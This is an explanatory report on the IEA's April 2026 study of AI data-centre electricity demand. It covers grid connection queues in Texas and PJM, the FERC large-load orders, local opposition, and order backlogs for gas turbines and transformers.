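# Power bottlenecks and supply options for data centres in the IEA's April 2026 report on AI

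## The IEA report and the electricity terms it uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that gathers energy statistics, makes projections and advises governments. Industrialised countries set it up in 1974, after the first oil crisis. It has 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and most of the European Union. China and India have looser ties to it as "association" countries. Since 2024, one of its main subjects has been the electricity used by data centres, which are buildings full of computers (servers) that store data and run software for people elsewhere. The IEA is particularly concerned with AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of servers built around specialised chips for training and running AI models.

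On 16 April 2026 the IEA published *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Three of its eleven questions concern how much electricity data centres will need, five concern how to power them, and three concern AI's effects on energy use and the energy industry. According to the report, slow grid connections and shortages of gas turbines, transformers and memory chips are limiting how fast data centres can grow. Developers have responded with on-site gas plants, batteries, flexible operation, long-term contracts and agreements for small nuclear reactors.

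The IEA first projected data-centre electricity use in 2017, according to its programme of AI work for 2025 and 2026, and in December 2024 it held a conference on the subject for more than 500 people. *Energy and AI*, by Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2025), followed in April 2025, with the same director and the same two lead authors as the 2026 report. It estimated that strained grids put around 20% of planned data-centre projects at risk of delay, a figure highlighted in NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. The IEA published a sequel after only a year because the bottlenecks had tightened and developers had started to propose ways round them. People had also taken up "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks in many steps and uses far more electricity than a simple text query. The IEA's central projection hardly changed, and it still expects data centres to use about twice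 as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025.

Spencer and colleagues name 30 outside reviewers who commented on drafts. Some came from governments, including Natural Resources Canada, the French ecology ministry, the European Commission's energy department and the Australian and Japanese delegations to the OECD. Many others work for companies with money at stake: Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run data centres; Nvidia, which sells the chips inside them; GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines; and Hitachi Energy and Schneider Electric, which make electrical equipment. The reviewers also include grid operators, such as PJM in the eastern United States, and independent researchers, such as Jonathan Koomey, who has published estimates of data-centre electricity use since 2007. A few reviewers' employers also supplied data. Global Energy Monitor compiled the list of gas plants the IEA relies on,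 and the Electric Power Research Institute measured how fully data centres use their grid connections.

Industry reviewers are good at catching technical mistakes but less good at catching optimism that the whole industry shares. Still, taking part in the review does not seem to have led to favourable treatment. A turbine maker was one of the reviewers, and the IEA still concluded that onsite gas plants may be no faster than waiting for a grid connection. The report gives the views of the IEA's staff (the Secretariat), not necessarily those of its member countries.

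Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and use by AI-focused centres rose by 50%. Global electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's press release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres still use only about 1.7% of the world's electricity, but on these figures they accounted for roughly a twelfth of the year's growth in demand.

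That growth was concentrated in a few places. Data centre electricity use in the United States rose from 183 to 224 TWh, which is 41 of the 69 TWh added worldwide. China's rose from 102 to 117 TWh and Europe's only from 68 to 72 TWh. A global average therefore hides most of the problem, which occurs on particular grids in particular regions.

The IEA estimates these totals rather than taking them from meter readings. It starts with the number of servers that manufacturers ship, makes an assumption about how heavily they are used, and adds cooling and other overheads. Company reports provide a partial check. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, up 20% from the year before, although the IEA inferred Amazon's share from the company's water figures. The companies had not yet published their 2025 figures when the IEA wrote its report.

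### Power and energy

A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a plant makes electricity or a customer uses it at one moment. A terawatt-hour measures energy, the amount used over time. Take a data centre that can draw 1 GW and on average draws 70% of that. A year has 8,760 hours, so it uses

1 GW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours = 6,132 gigawatt-hours, or about 6.1 TWh a year.

The difference matters because a grid stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Engineers must size the power plant, the line and the transformer for the full gigawatt, even if the data centre seldom draws it. Almost every bottleneck in the electricity system is therefore a shortage of gigawatts at certain hours in certain places. A region can have plenty of energy over the year and still have no room for another large customer on the hottest afternoon in August. This also means a data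 centre may be much easier to connect if it can cut its demand for a few hours a year.

The IEA defines the *load factor* as average demand divided by peak demand, and the *capacity utilisation rate* as average demand divided by nameplate capacity, the maximum power the equipment is rated to draw. The world's data centres had 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025. Running at full capacity all year, they would have used about 1,000 TWh, but they used a little under half of that. A data centre can have a high load factor and a low capacity utilisation rate if its demand is nearly constant but much of its connection is unused. This can happen because operators install servers gradually and often request a bigger connection than they need at the start.

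### From the power plant to the server

In a gas-fired plant, burning gas spins a turbine, which turns a generator. A transformer next to the plant then raises the voltage for transmission to reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires. For a given amount of power, ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current. Heat loss grows with the square of the current, so it falls to a hundredth.

High-voltage transmission lines carry the electricity to a substation, a yard where switches connect the lines and transformers lower the voltage again. The data centre joins the grid at the substation. A *grid connection* is both the physical link and the contract for it. The grid operator normally grants one only after studying whether the existing lines and substations can carry the new load or need upgrades first. Projects waiting for that study, for approval or for construction make up the *connection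 queue*.

On the site, more transformers lower the voltage further. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. The UPS is usually a bank of batteries that powers the site through the first seconds or minutes of a power failure. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* gives a typical breakdown from the 2025 report, in which servers use about 60% of the electricity, data storage and networking about 5% each, and cooling 7% to 30%. Engineers measure the overhead by *power usage effectiveness*, the site's total consumption divided by that of its computing equipment. The IEA puts the world average for 2025 at 1.38, so for every 100 units of electricity that reach the computers, another 38 go to cooling, power equipment and lighting. The largest operators, known as hyperscalers,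 achieve about 1.13.

Each bottleneck occurs at a different stage of this path. The turbine shortage is at the start, slow construction delays the transmission lines, and the queue forms at the substation. The transformer shortage affects every point where the voltage changes, on both the utility's network and the data centre's site. The memory shortage comes at the end, and it limits demand for electricity rather than supply, because unfinished servers draw no power. A project needs every stage to work, so fixing one bottleneck may still leave it delayed by the next.

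The supply options can be understood using the same path. A gas plant on the data centre's own site removes the need for long lines and, if it runs without a grid connection, avoids the connection queue, but the developer still has to buy turbines and transformers. Batteries near the servers smooth the data centre's demand on the rest of the system. Flexible operation reduces the power drawn when the lines are most heavily loaded. A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular generator at agreed terms. It changes who pays that generator and may get a new plant built, but the electricity still arrives through the same lines and substation.

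### Fast buildings and slow grids

The problem underlying the whole report is that data centres take less time to build than the infrastructure that powers them. A developer can build a data centre in one to two years, while new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to figures from the 2025 report in NS Energy. Getting a grid connection or a large gas turbine can also take years.

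The IEA treats one to two years as a general rule, and its satellite work suggests that the rule holds even for very large sites. It followed 21 AI-focused data centres in the United States, each designed for between 0.6 and 5 gigawatts (GW). Within 18 months, their completed floor space tripled, as did their estimated capacity, which reached more than 6 GW in total. Nineteen of the 21 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, and many will draw far more power than the nearby urban area.

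Utilities do not know how much demand is coming, which makes the difference in speed harder to handle. A utility that builds for every announced project may leave its customers paying for lines that nobody uses, and one that waits for certainty will be years late. The IEA treats this uncertainty and the difference in speed as the main way data centres could push up electricity prices. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook* warned in November 2026 that surging investment in data centres was pushing grids towards their limits.

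In June, Kauf (2026) presented the findings for the IEA in *Key questions on energy and AI*, with a timeline of six bottlenecks: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory, and advanced packaging. Advanced packaging is the last stage of chip production, in which the maker seals the silicon into its casing. The report adds a seventh bottleneck, local opposition. The IEA's judgements and the main evidence for each are, in brief, as follows.

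| | The IEA's verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Constraints** | | |
| Grid connections | Reforms are under way, but progress will take time | Queue records |
| New transmission lines | Much slower to build than data centres | Typical construction times |
| Gas turbines | Order books are full; makers are expanding cautiously | Orders and delivery times |
| Transformers | Waits and prices have risen | Delivery times |
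| Memory and chip packaging | Memory now limits the output of AI servers | Prices, stocks, analysts' forecasts |
| Local opposition | A growing cause of delay and cancellation | Counts of blocked projects |
| **Supply options** | | |
| Onsite gas plants | Often dearer than grid power, and not clearly faster | Satellite images, project lists, cost calculations |
| Batteries | Critical for AI loads; useful to the grid if incentives are right | Load measurements, projections |
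| Flexible operation | Could speed up connections; contracts and costly idle chips stand in the way | System studies, trials |
| PPAs for renewables and existing nuclear plants | A main way of buying power, though the grid often delivers a different mix | Signed contracts |
| Small modular reactors | A large pipeline, mostly without firm financing | Conditional agreements |
| Next-generation geothermal | Promising but early; needs public support | Contracts, first projects |

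The evidence in the last column varies considerably in strength. An application to a connection queue commits a developer to little, and a developer may file several for one project while looking for the best site. A turbine order is a stronger commitment, but the order book does not always show whether the turbine will serve a data centre or an ordinary utility. Satellite images are strong evidence that someone had cleared land or put up a building by a certain date, but they cannot show when the plant will run.

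Estimates of the cost of onsite power depend on the gas price and failure rate that the analyst assumes. Measurements of how AI servers draw power are reliable for the site where engineers took them but much less reliable for other sites. Contracts range from a binding purchase of output from an existing nuclear plant to a commitment to buy from a reactor that nobody has yet financed. Weaknesses in a projection's inputs also affect its results.

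The demand model, the satellite tracking and the cost calculation are the IEA's own work, but most of the figures on orders, prices and contracts come from commercial firms such as S&P Global, Wood Mackenzie and BloombergNEF, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Although all these sources report in gigawatts, their figures cannot simply be added together or compared, because they measure different things. Queue figures count requests, order-book figures count machines that someone has agreed to buy, and figures from conditional reactor agreements count capacity that may never be built.

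## Connection queues, permits and local opposition

### From application to first power

The developer of a large data centre first applies to the local utility or the grid operator, giving the site, the peak power it wants and the date. Engineers call anything that draws power a load, and the biggest customers "large loads". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between US states. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak of at least 50 megawatts (MW) and a connection above 69 kilovolts. A 1 GW AI campus is twenty times the 50 MW threshold.

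In the study, engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid and look at the worst hours of the year. They then remove lines and transformers from the model one at a time, because the grid has to keep working if any one of them fails. Suppose two lines feed a substation and each can carry 600 MW. If one fails, the other has to carry everything, so the operator can promise only 600 MW of the combined 1,200 MW. Existing customers use 300 MW at the peak, which leaves 300 MW for new ones. A 500 MW data centre would bring the total to 800 MW, so the substation would need a third line or bigger ones.

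Next, the developer and the utility agree on who pays. The utility gets permits, orders equipment and builds. Engineers then test the protective switches and energise the connection. Power demand rises as servers arrive.

Spencer and colleagues report that waits for a grid connection can be as long as five to ten years in many jurisdictions, which they don't name. That is the upper end of the range, not the average. Construction probably accounts for most of the wait. A new transmission line takes four to eight years, and adding a year or two for the study and contract would give a total of five to ten. A site that can use existing lines avoids most of that wait.

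Projects also delay each other. Where engineers study applications in order, they assume that earlier projects will be built. If one drops out, the results for later projects change, and the engineers may have to redo those studies. New power plants need the same kind of study, as Spencer and colleagues point out, so data centres have joined a system that was already backed up. In Texas, 225 GW of wind and solar projects were waiting to connect in January 2026, along with 57 GW of gas plants, double the gas capacity waiting nine months earlier.

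PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, has no queue for large loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Instead, utilities ask PJM to raise its demand forecast to allow for the customers they expect, and PJM decides how much of each request to accept. Twelve utilities made such requests in September 2026. PJM's figures are therefore vetted forecasts, unlike Texas's, which are raw requests.

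### Requests against peak demand

Texas has an unusually clear record because its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), publishes data on both new customers and new power plants. The IEA report covers this record up to January 2026. Two later figures come from trade press articles by Walton (2026). *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* gives the total for June, and *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* gives an estimate for August.

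| Date | Large-load requests in Texas | Multiple of the record peak demand (85 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 GW | 0.7 |
| April 2025 | 130 GW | 1.5 |
| January 2026 | over 230 GW | 2.7 |
| June 2026 | 438 GW | 5.2 |
| August 2026 | 474 GW | 5.6 |

Data centres' share of the requests rose from about three-quarters at the start of this period to almost 90% by June 2026. The latest total is about twice the one in the IEA's report.

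Requests have exceeded peak demand elsewhere too. In Alberta, Canada, where the government had set out to attract data centres, developers asked for 16 GW, more than the province uses at its peak. The grid operator set a temporary cap of 1.2 GW to protect reliability. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

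### What a queue cannot prove

Developers cannot build most of the data centre capacity they have asked to connect to the Texas grid this decade. Data centres accounted for just under 394 GW of the June queue, more than three times the 114 GW installed worldwide in 2025. Analysts cited by Spencer and colleagues estimate that the supply of memory chips limits the world to about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. At that rate, filling the Texas queue would take the world's entire output of AI servers for more than a decade, even after allowing for the power used for cooling.

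Duplicate requests are one reason the queue is so long. A 1 GW project with applications at three sites adds 3 GW to the queues but at most 1 GW to demand. Some applicants have no customer yet and hope a place in the queue will attract one to their site. Queue totals combine their requests with those of hyperscalers that have already ordered servers.

Forecasts based on ERCOT's own connection queue imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production within six years. ERCOT says these forecasts are wrong because of the influx of data centres, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), a republished Texas Tribune article.

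Traders also seem to doubt that all the requests in the queue will turn into demand. Prices agreed in March 2026 for electricity delivered in northern Texas were roughly flat through to 2030, apart from seasonal changes. If traders expected demand to double or triple without matching supply, these prices would be much higher. Spencer and colleagues offer several explanations, including rapid construction of solar, wind and batteries, the importance of gas prices, and doubt about the requests. The flat prices are only weak evidence for any one explanation, and few people trade electricity for delivery several years ahead.

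PJM's latest projection for 2026 is lower than the one it made a year earlier, but its long-term projections keep rising. This may be because speculative projects drop out of the forecast as their opening dates approach, while new ones raise the forecasts for later years. Or the projects may be real but delayed by the shortages the IEA describes. The forecasts alone don't show which explanation is right, and each is probably true of some projects.

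These errors already cost money. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and it bases the amount of capacity it buys partly on its demand forecast. Prices reached the regulatory cap in two successive auctions, and PJM's independent market monitor identified projected data-centre demand as a key cause. Slow connections for new power plants and lower ratings for some gas plants also contributed. A data centre that never opens can therefore raise other customers' bills if the forecast includes it.

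Even if developers built only a tenth of what they had requested in Texas by August, they would add 47 GW of demand, more than half the state's record peak.

### Why the strain is local

Data centres use under 2% of the world's electricity but as much as 20% to 30% in some states and metropolitan areas. Spencer and colleagues define a cluster as a group of data centres with a combined capacity of at least 500 MW, using a radius of 100 km. About 60% of the world's data centre capacity is in such clusters. The share will exceed 65% when the data centres now under construction open, and 70% if developers also build everything they have announced.

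Data centres cluster where they can get the networks, land and power they need. Northern Virginia, the biggest cluster, already has fibre-optic networks that would have to be built from scratch in a new location. Nearly all the planned capacity in Virginia and Ohio would enlarge existing clusters. In Texas, most would form new clusters near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin, where land and power are available. Europe's planned capacity is more spread out, although its share in clusters is also set to pass 50%.

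Grid connections are a problem because neighbouring data centres share lines. In the example above, the first 300 MW data centre can connect at once, but the second has to wait for a new line. A spare line 500 km away helps neither. AES Ohio, a utility in PJM's area, expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak, according to FERC. PJM forecast that peak demand across its area would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that.

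All but two of the 21 large US AI sites in the IEA's satellite study are within 65 km of a city, even though training a model doesn't require fast responses to nearby users. A circle of that radius covers about 13,000 square kilometres, much of it farmland, so the finding shows that developers have mostly avoided remote places, not that they build in cities. Still, a site 40 km from a city often relies on the same high-voltage lines as the city.

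### Queue reforms and the evidence for them

Regulators have tried to remove weak applications from the queue and process strong ones faster. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (November 2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, reviewed these policies in 17 markets. The report, which Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned, found that most are too new for anyone to tell how long connections take under them.

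Readiness tests are the simplest reform. They require an applicant to show, for example, that it controls the land before it can enter the queue. They are easy to write, cost a serious developer little, and are becoming universal. But a speculator can also meet the land requirement by buying an option on a site. BloombergNEF found minimal evidence that strict tests lead to faster connections.

The evidence is stronger for financial commitments. These are application fees, deposits, or contracts that oblige a customer to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less. After Ohio Power introduced such terms for large loads, its pipeline shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. This is the clearest result in the review, and it suggests that the applicants for more than half the pipeline were unwilling to commit money to it. It doesn't show whether the remaining 13 GW will connect sooner,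 or whether the projects that left Ohio applied in another state. If Texas's queue shrank in the same proportion, about 205 GW would remain, still more than twice the state's record peak demand.

The size and type of the commitment also matter. PJM charges power plants a deposit of $15,000 per MW to enter one of its fast-track processes. At that rate, a 500 MW data centre would deposit $7.5 million. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre of that size costs $20 billion to $25 billion, so the deposit would be less than 0.04% of the cost. It would deter someone filing ten applications with borrowed money, but not a company as large as Microsoft. Minimum payments over many years are a heavier burden. Spencer and colleagues report that regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed some mix of deposits, minimum bills lasting up to 20 years, and exit fees. They expect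 these measures to protect utilities better than they protect households.

Group studies are meant to keep one project's withdrawal from upsetting the results for the next. Engineers study many applications together and work out one set of upgrades for all of them. Texas regulators approved such a process in June 2026, and ERCOT called the first group "Batch Zero". In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, and ERCOT delayed the study. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that applicants may lose access to the grid if they don't disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on the community. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reported that some developers, including Skybox and Mara, soon committed to the governor's standards, and that power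 companies backed the group study. By November, BloombergNEF still had no evidence that Batch Zero had helped.

Some places no longer allocate grid connections on a first come, first served basis. Singapore requires data centres to serve national strategic aims, Spain ranks applications by sustainability, and Germany's grid operators give more weight to projects that are technically ready. None of them lets applicants bid on price, although the French utility EDF does so for sites it is offering. Competitive selection is a sensible way to share out scarce capacity, but it doesn't add any. Grid operators can also offer a non-firm connection, which lets a data centre connect sooner if it agrees to cut its demand at certain times.

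#### Bringing your own generation

Under a "bring your own generation" rule, a data centre gets faster grid access if it pays for new power plants that offset its demand. These plants feed the grid, whereas an onsite plant lets the data centre avoid the queue altogether. BloombergNEF concluded that such rules can speed up access, but that their effect on emissions depends on the details. In many US regions, a developer can meet the rule by paying for a new gas plant. Ireland's rules also encourage gas, but the developer must then match 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable energy.

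These rules only work if the new plants can connect quickly. PJM has opened a temporary fast lane for them, which the law firm Orrick describes in *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). The fast lane takes up to ten requests a year, each for at least 250 MW of capacity that can be running within three years. PJM expects to get from request to signed agreement in about ten months. But the scheme ends after 2027, and even a plant that enters it promptly may not run until around 2029.

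Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central United States, has gone further. In January 2026 FERC accepted its plan for a special process to study large loads and the generation that serves them. A separate SPP fast-track process for power plants had 36 active requests in July, for about 13.3 GW, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026), and SPP expected the developers to sign agreements in September. That would make it one of the quickest of these schemes, though the plants would not start running until some time after the agreements were signed.

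### The federal rule in the United States

As of early December 2026, the United States has no uniform federal rule on connecting large loads, only a set of federal orders and the grid operators' replies to them.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads to the interstate grid. He wanted a final decision by 30 April 2026, according to the *FERC docket tracker* kept by ACEG, a group that campaigns for more transmission. The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, lawyers wrote in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026). On 18 June FERC sent separate orders to the six regional operators it regulates instead of writing one national rule. ERCOT, the Texas operator, was not included because its grid lies largely outside FERC's authority. Sorg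 and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

Each operator had to defend its existing rules or say how it would change them. In its order to PJM, FERC found that the rules appeared to be unjust and unreasonable because they lacked adequate provisions on how to apply, how studies work, who pays for grid upgrades, service for customers willing to limit their demand, and power plants built close to a large load. FERC also said that it did not mean to disrupt existing contracts and that any new rules should allow time to finish contracts that were nearly complete. Developers who expect the new terms to be worse therefore have a reason to sign now.

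FERC's task is harder because states regulate sales to final customers, including data centres, so it has to work through the transmission service that utilities buy for them. In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut the supply of large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). A bring-your-own-generation rule is therefore on firmer legal ground in the United States if it offers faster service than if it threatens disconnection.

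The operators had 60 days to reply and could ask for up to 90 more, according to NASUCA (2026), the association of state consumer advocates. Five of the six have now submitted plans, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). Under the most ambitious plan, PJM would study new large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and making costs clearer, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

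There is a good engineering argument for PJM's idea. If someone builds a 500 MW power plant beside the 500 MW data centre in the earlier example, little extra power has to come in over the two lines, and the third line may be unnecessary. Studying the two projects separately could miss this and lead to upgrades for each. But the saving depends on the data centre cutting its demand whenever the power plant breaks down. Otherwise, the lines have to carry the full load.

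Large corporate buyers of electricity oppose the plan. Writing for their trade association in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) argued that a "mega queue" would slow both new power plants and new customers. This could happen if one uncertain project in a joint study held up the rest, a risk in any large group study, but no trial has tested PJM's version. FERC has yet to rule on the plans. Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that FERC commissioner David LaCerte said in June that the commission would dictate solutions if the operators failed to provide them.

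### Local opposition and moratoria

Besides permission to connect to the grid, a data centre usually needs a town or county to approve its use of the land, and a new transmission line needs permits along its route. Many of these decisions involve public hearings, so residents can stop a project even after it has passed every grid study. Spencer and colleagues report that residents object mainly because of electricity prices and the local environment.

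The main counts of data centre projects blocked or delayed by opposition come from Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes in the United States. The IEA used its figure for the second quarter of 2025, which was 20 projects worth $98 billion. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, for the first quarter of 2026. The latest count, reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), is 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

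Over the year, the number of disputed projects more than doubled while their total value fell by almost a third, so the average value dropped from $4.9 billion to $1.5 billion. Opposition appears to have spread from a few very large projects to many smaller ones, which fits the growth in the number of local groups. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports 833 such groups across 49 states, double the earlier number.

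The totals for delayed and blocked projects overstate the capacity lost, because they count a project that waits three months for a second hearing along with one that its developer abandons. A developer rejected by one county can also apply in another. These setbacks still delay construction, which is particularly a problem for a company that hoped to build in 18 months.

Some politicians want to pause data centre construction. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and in 14 states, members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to impose one, according to Data Center Watch. At least 37 states offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025, and Spencer and colleagues warn that opposition could put these at risk.

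Singapore paused new data centre projects nationwide in 2019. It has since eased the pause slightly, inviting applications for 200 MW of additional capacity.

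## Order books and delivery times for turbines, transformers and memory chips

A data centre that has its permits and a place on the grid still needs equipment, much of which is scarce. Spencer and colleagues, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, put the *lead time*, the wait between order and delivery, at around five years for gas turbines and an average of two to three years for transformers. A developer who orders everything on the day construction starts could finish the building within two years, then wait up to another year for transformers and about three more years for a turbine.

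Other sources agree about turbines. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, says large turbines take more than five years to arrive. Noble expects a turbine ordered in 2026 to start running, on average, in 2031. In July, an executive at Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that delivery takes five years and that order books are full through 2030 (*Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). By then, GE Vernova, the largest American maker, was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). Makers have a reason to stress scarcity, because it encourages customers to book early, but Noble gives a similar estimate and works for an institute that doesn't sell turbines.

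Buyers spend most of those five years waiting for a manufacturing slot. GE Vernova planned to be able to build 20 GW of turbines a year by mid-2026. At that rate, a backlog of 116 GW would take almost six years to build.

Some of the 116 GW may never become turbines. In October 2025 the total was 62 GW, of which only 29 GW was firm orders, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025). The other 33 GW was slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule for a customer who has not yet made a firm order. A reservation is better evidence of demand than an application to a connection queue, because the maker has agreed to set aside factory time. The total reached 83 GW by the end of 2025, according to GE Vernova, and grew by another 33 GW in the next six months.

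### Who ordered the turbines

Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This figure covers turbines for every purpose, but Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* wrongly reported it as the rise in orders for turbines "to power data centres".

Spencer and colleagues don't state the world total in their text, but it follows from two figures they do give. US buyers ordered roughly 54 GW, and buyers elsewhere accounted for nearly 60% of the market. If "nearly 60%" means 58%, the US share was 42%, and the total was

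54 GW ÷ 0.42 = 129 GW, or about 130 GW.

The IEA identified about 10% of the US orders as meant to power data centres directly. Another 24 GW of orders were in states where data centres' power use is already high or growing fast.

| Turbines ordered in 2025 | GW | Share of world orders |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 76 | 58% |
| US, tracked as directly for data centres | 5 | 4% |
| US, other orders in states with high or fast-growing data-centre load | 24 | 18% |
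| US, all other orders | 25 | 19% |

Data centres therefore account for between 4% and 23% of world orders. The upper figure assumes that every turbine ordered in those states was for data centres, which is unlikely because the same utilities also serve homes, factories and shops. The lower figure is probably too low, since it leaves out turbines that utilities bought because data centres were using up their spare capacity. Outside the United States, the IEA found that data centres had been a major cause of growth in electricity demand in only a few countries, such as Ireland and Malaysia.

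This is why the IEA says that data centres were not the main driver of the surge worldwide. The evidence supports that conclusion better for total orders than for the increase in orders. Orders rose 70% to 130 GW, so they were about 76 GW in 2024. Buyers outside the United States ordered a third more than the year before, so their orders must have grown from about 57 GW to 76 GW. US orders must therefore have grown from about 19 GW to 54 GW. On these figures, US buyers placed about 40% of the orders but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase.

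The IEA is probably right that data centres were not the main driver of the growth in orders. The two groups of US orders linked to data centres total 29 GW, slightly more than half of the worldwide increase. Data centres could be the main driver only if almost all of that 29 GW were both new in 2025 and due to data centres, which is hard to believe, particularly since orders also rose sharply in states with few data centres. However, data centres mattered more to the growth in orders than their share of total orders suggests.

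The IEA also attributes the long waits to electrification, the return of manufacturing to the United States, and a "scarcity mentality", in which companies order early because they fear the wait will grow. Early orders lengthen the wait for everyone, which gives other companies more reason to order early.

Other estimates of the 2025 total are lower. Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, says only that orders passed 100 GW, making 2025 the second-strongest year on record. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* cites a Wood Mackenzie figure of 110 GW. The estimates may differ because the firms counted different turbines or stopped counting on different dates. A lower total would raise the data-centre share only slightly.

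The IEA's breakdown covers 2025, and data centres have probably become more important since then. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double in six months* (Martos, August 2026) found that half of the gas-fired capacity in development in the United States was meant to power data centres directly. Developers haven't ordered turbines for all of those projects, so this share doesn't measure orders. Buyers ordered a record 38 GW of turbines in a single quarter, 71% more than a year earlier, according to *Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026).

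### Why turbine makers are expanding cautiously

The leading makers can build about 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year. If they had received all 130 GW of orders placed in 2025, their backlog would have grown by at least 70 GW, more than a year's output. The actual gap between orders and capacity is somewhat smaller because other companies also make turbines. Energy Central reports that Wood Mackenzie puts orders at 110 GW and manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW.

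Spencer and colleagues list the expansion plans of six manufacturers.

| Maker | Main product | Earlier or current output | Planned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Large gas turbines | 20 GW a year by mid-2026 | 24 GW by 2028 |
| Siemens Energy | Large gas turbines | 17 GW in 2024; average of 22 GW in 2025–2027 | 30 GW by 2028–2030 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Large gas turbines | Not given | 30% more |
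| Caterpillar | Small gas turbines | 1.2 GW at its 2022 peak | 250% more by 2030 |
| Bloom Energy | Fuel cells | Not given | 2 GW by 2026 |
| Boom Supersonic | Small gas turbines | Not given | 2 GW by 2028 |

GE Vernova and Siemens Energy would together increase production from about 42 GW a year to 54 GW, using only existing factories. At 24 GW a year, GE Vernova would still need almost five years to clear its July backlog, even if it took no new orders.

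Turbine makers have reason to be cautious. The only year with more orders than 2025 came during the boom of the early 2000s, when independent American power companies rushed to build gas plants. Demand then collapsed, and the makers had more factory space than they needed for much of the next two decades. A new factory takes years to build and decades to earn back its cost, and one that opened in 2030, just as the backlog ran out, could stand half empty.

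Some analysts already expect orders to fall. Wood Mackenzie thought they would peak in 2026. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, warned of a temporary peak. The title of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* may also be an early sign of slowing. But one slower quarter after a record isn't much evidence, and a company with a five-year backlog can have several without running out of work.

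The shortage is also profitable for manufacturers. Wood Mackenzie expects turbine prices to reach $600 per kilowatt in 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. Siemens Energy more than doubled its profit margin to 12.4% in its 2026 financial year, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026), and announced that it would buy back up to €9 billion more of its own shares. With that much money to return to shareholders, the company could afford to build more factories.

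Energy Central reports that makers are spending heavily to expand but are short of specialised workers and components. New buildings wouldn't solve either problem quickly. It is hard to tell how much of the slow expansion is a choice. This affects how long the equipment shortage will last, because makers can choose to expand faster when they become more confident in demand, but training skilled workers takes years.

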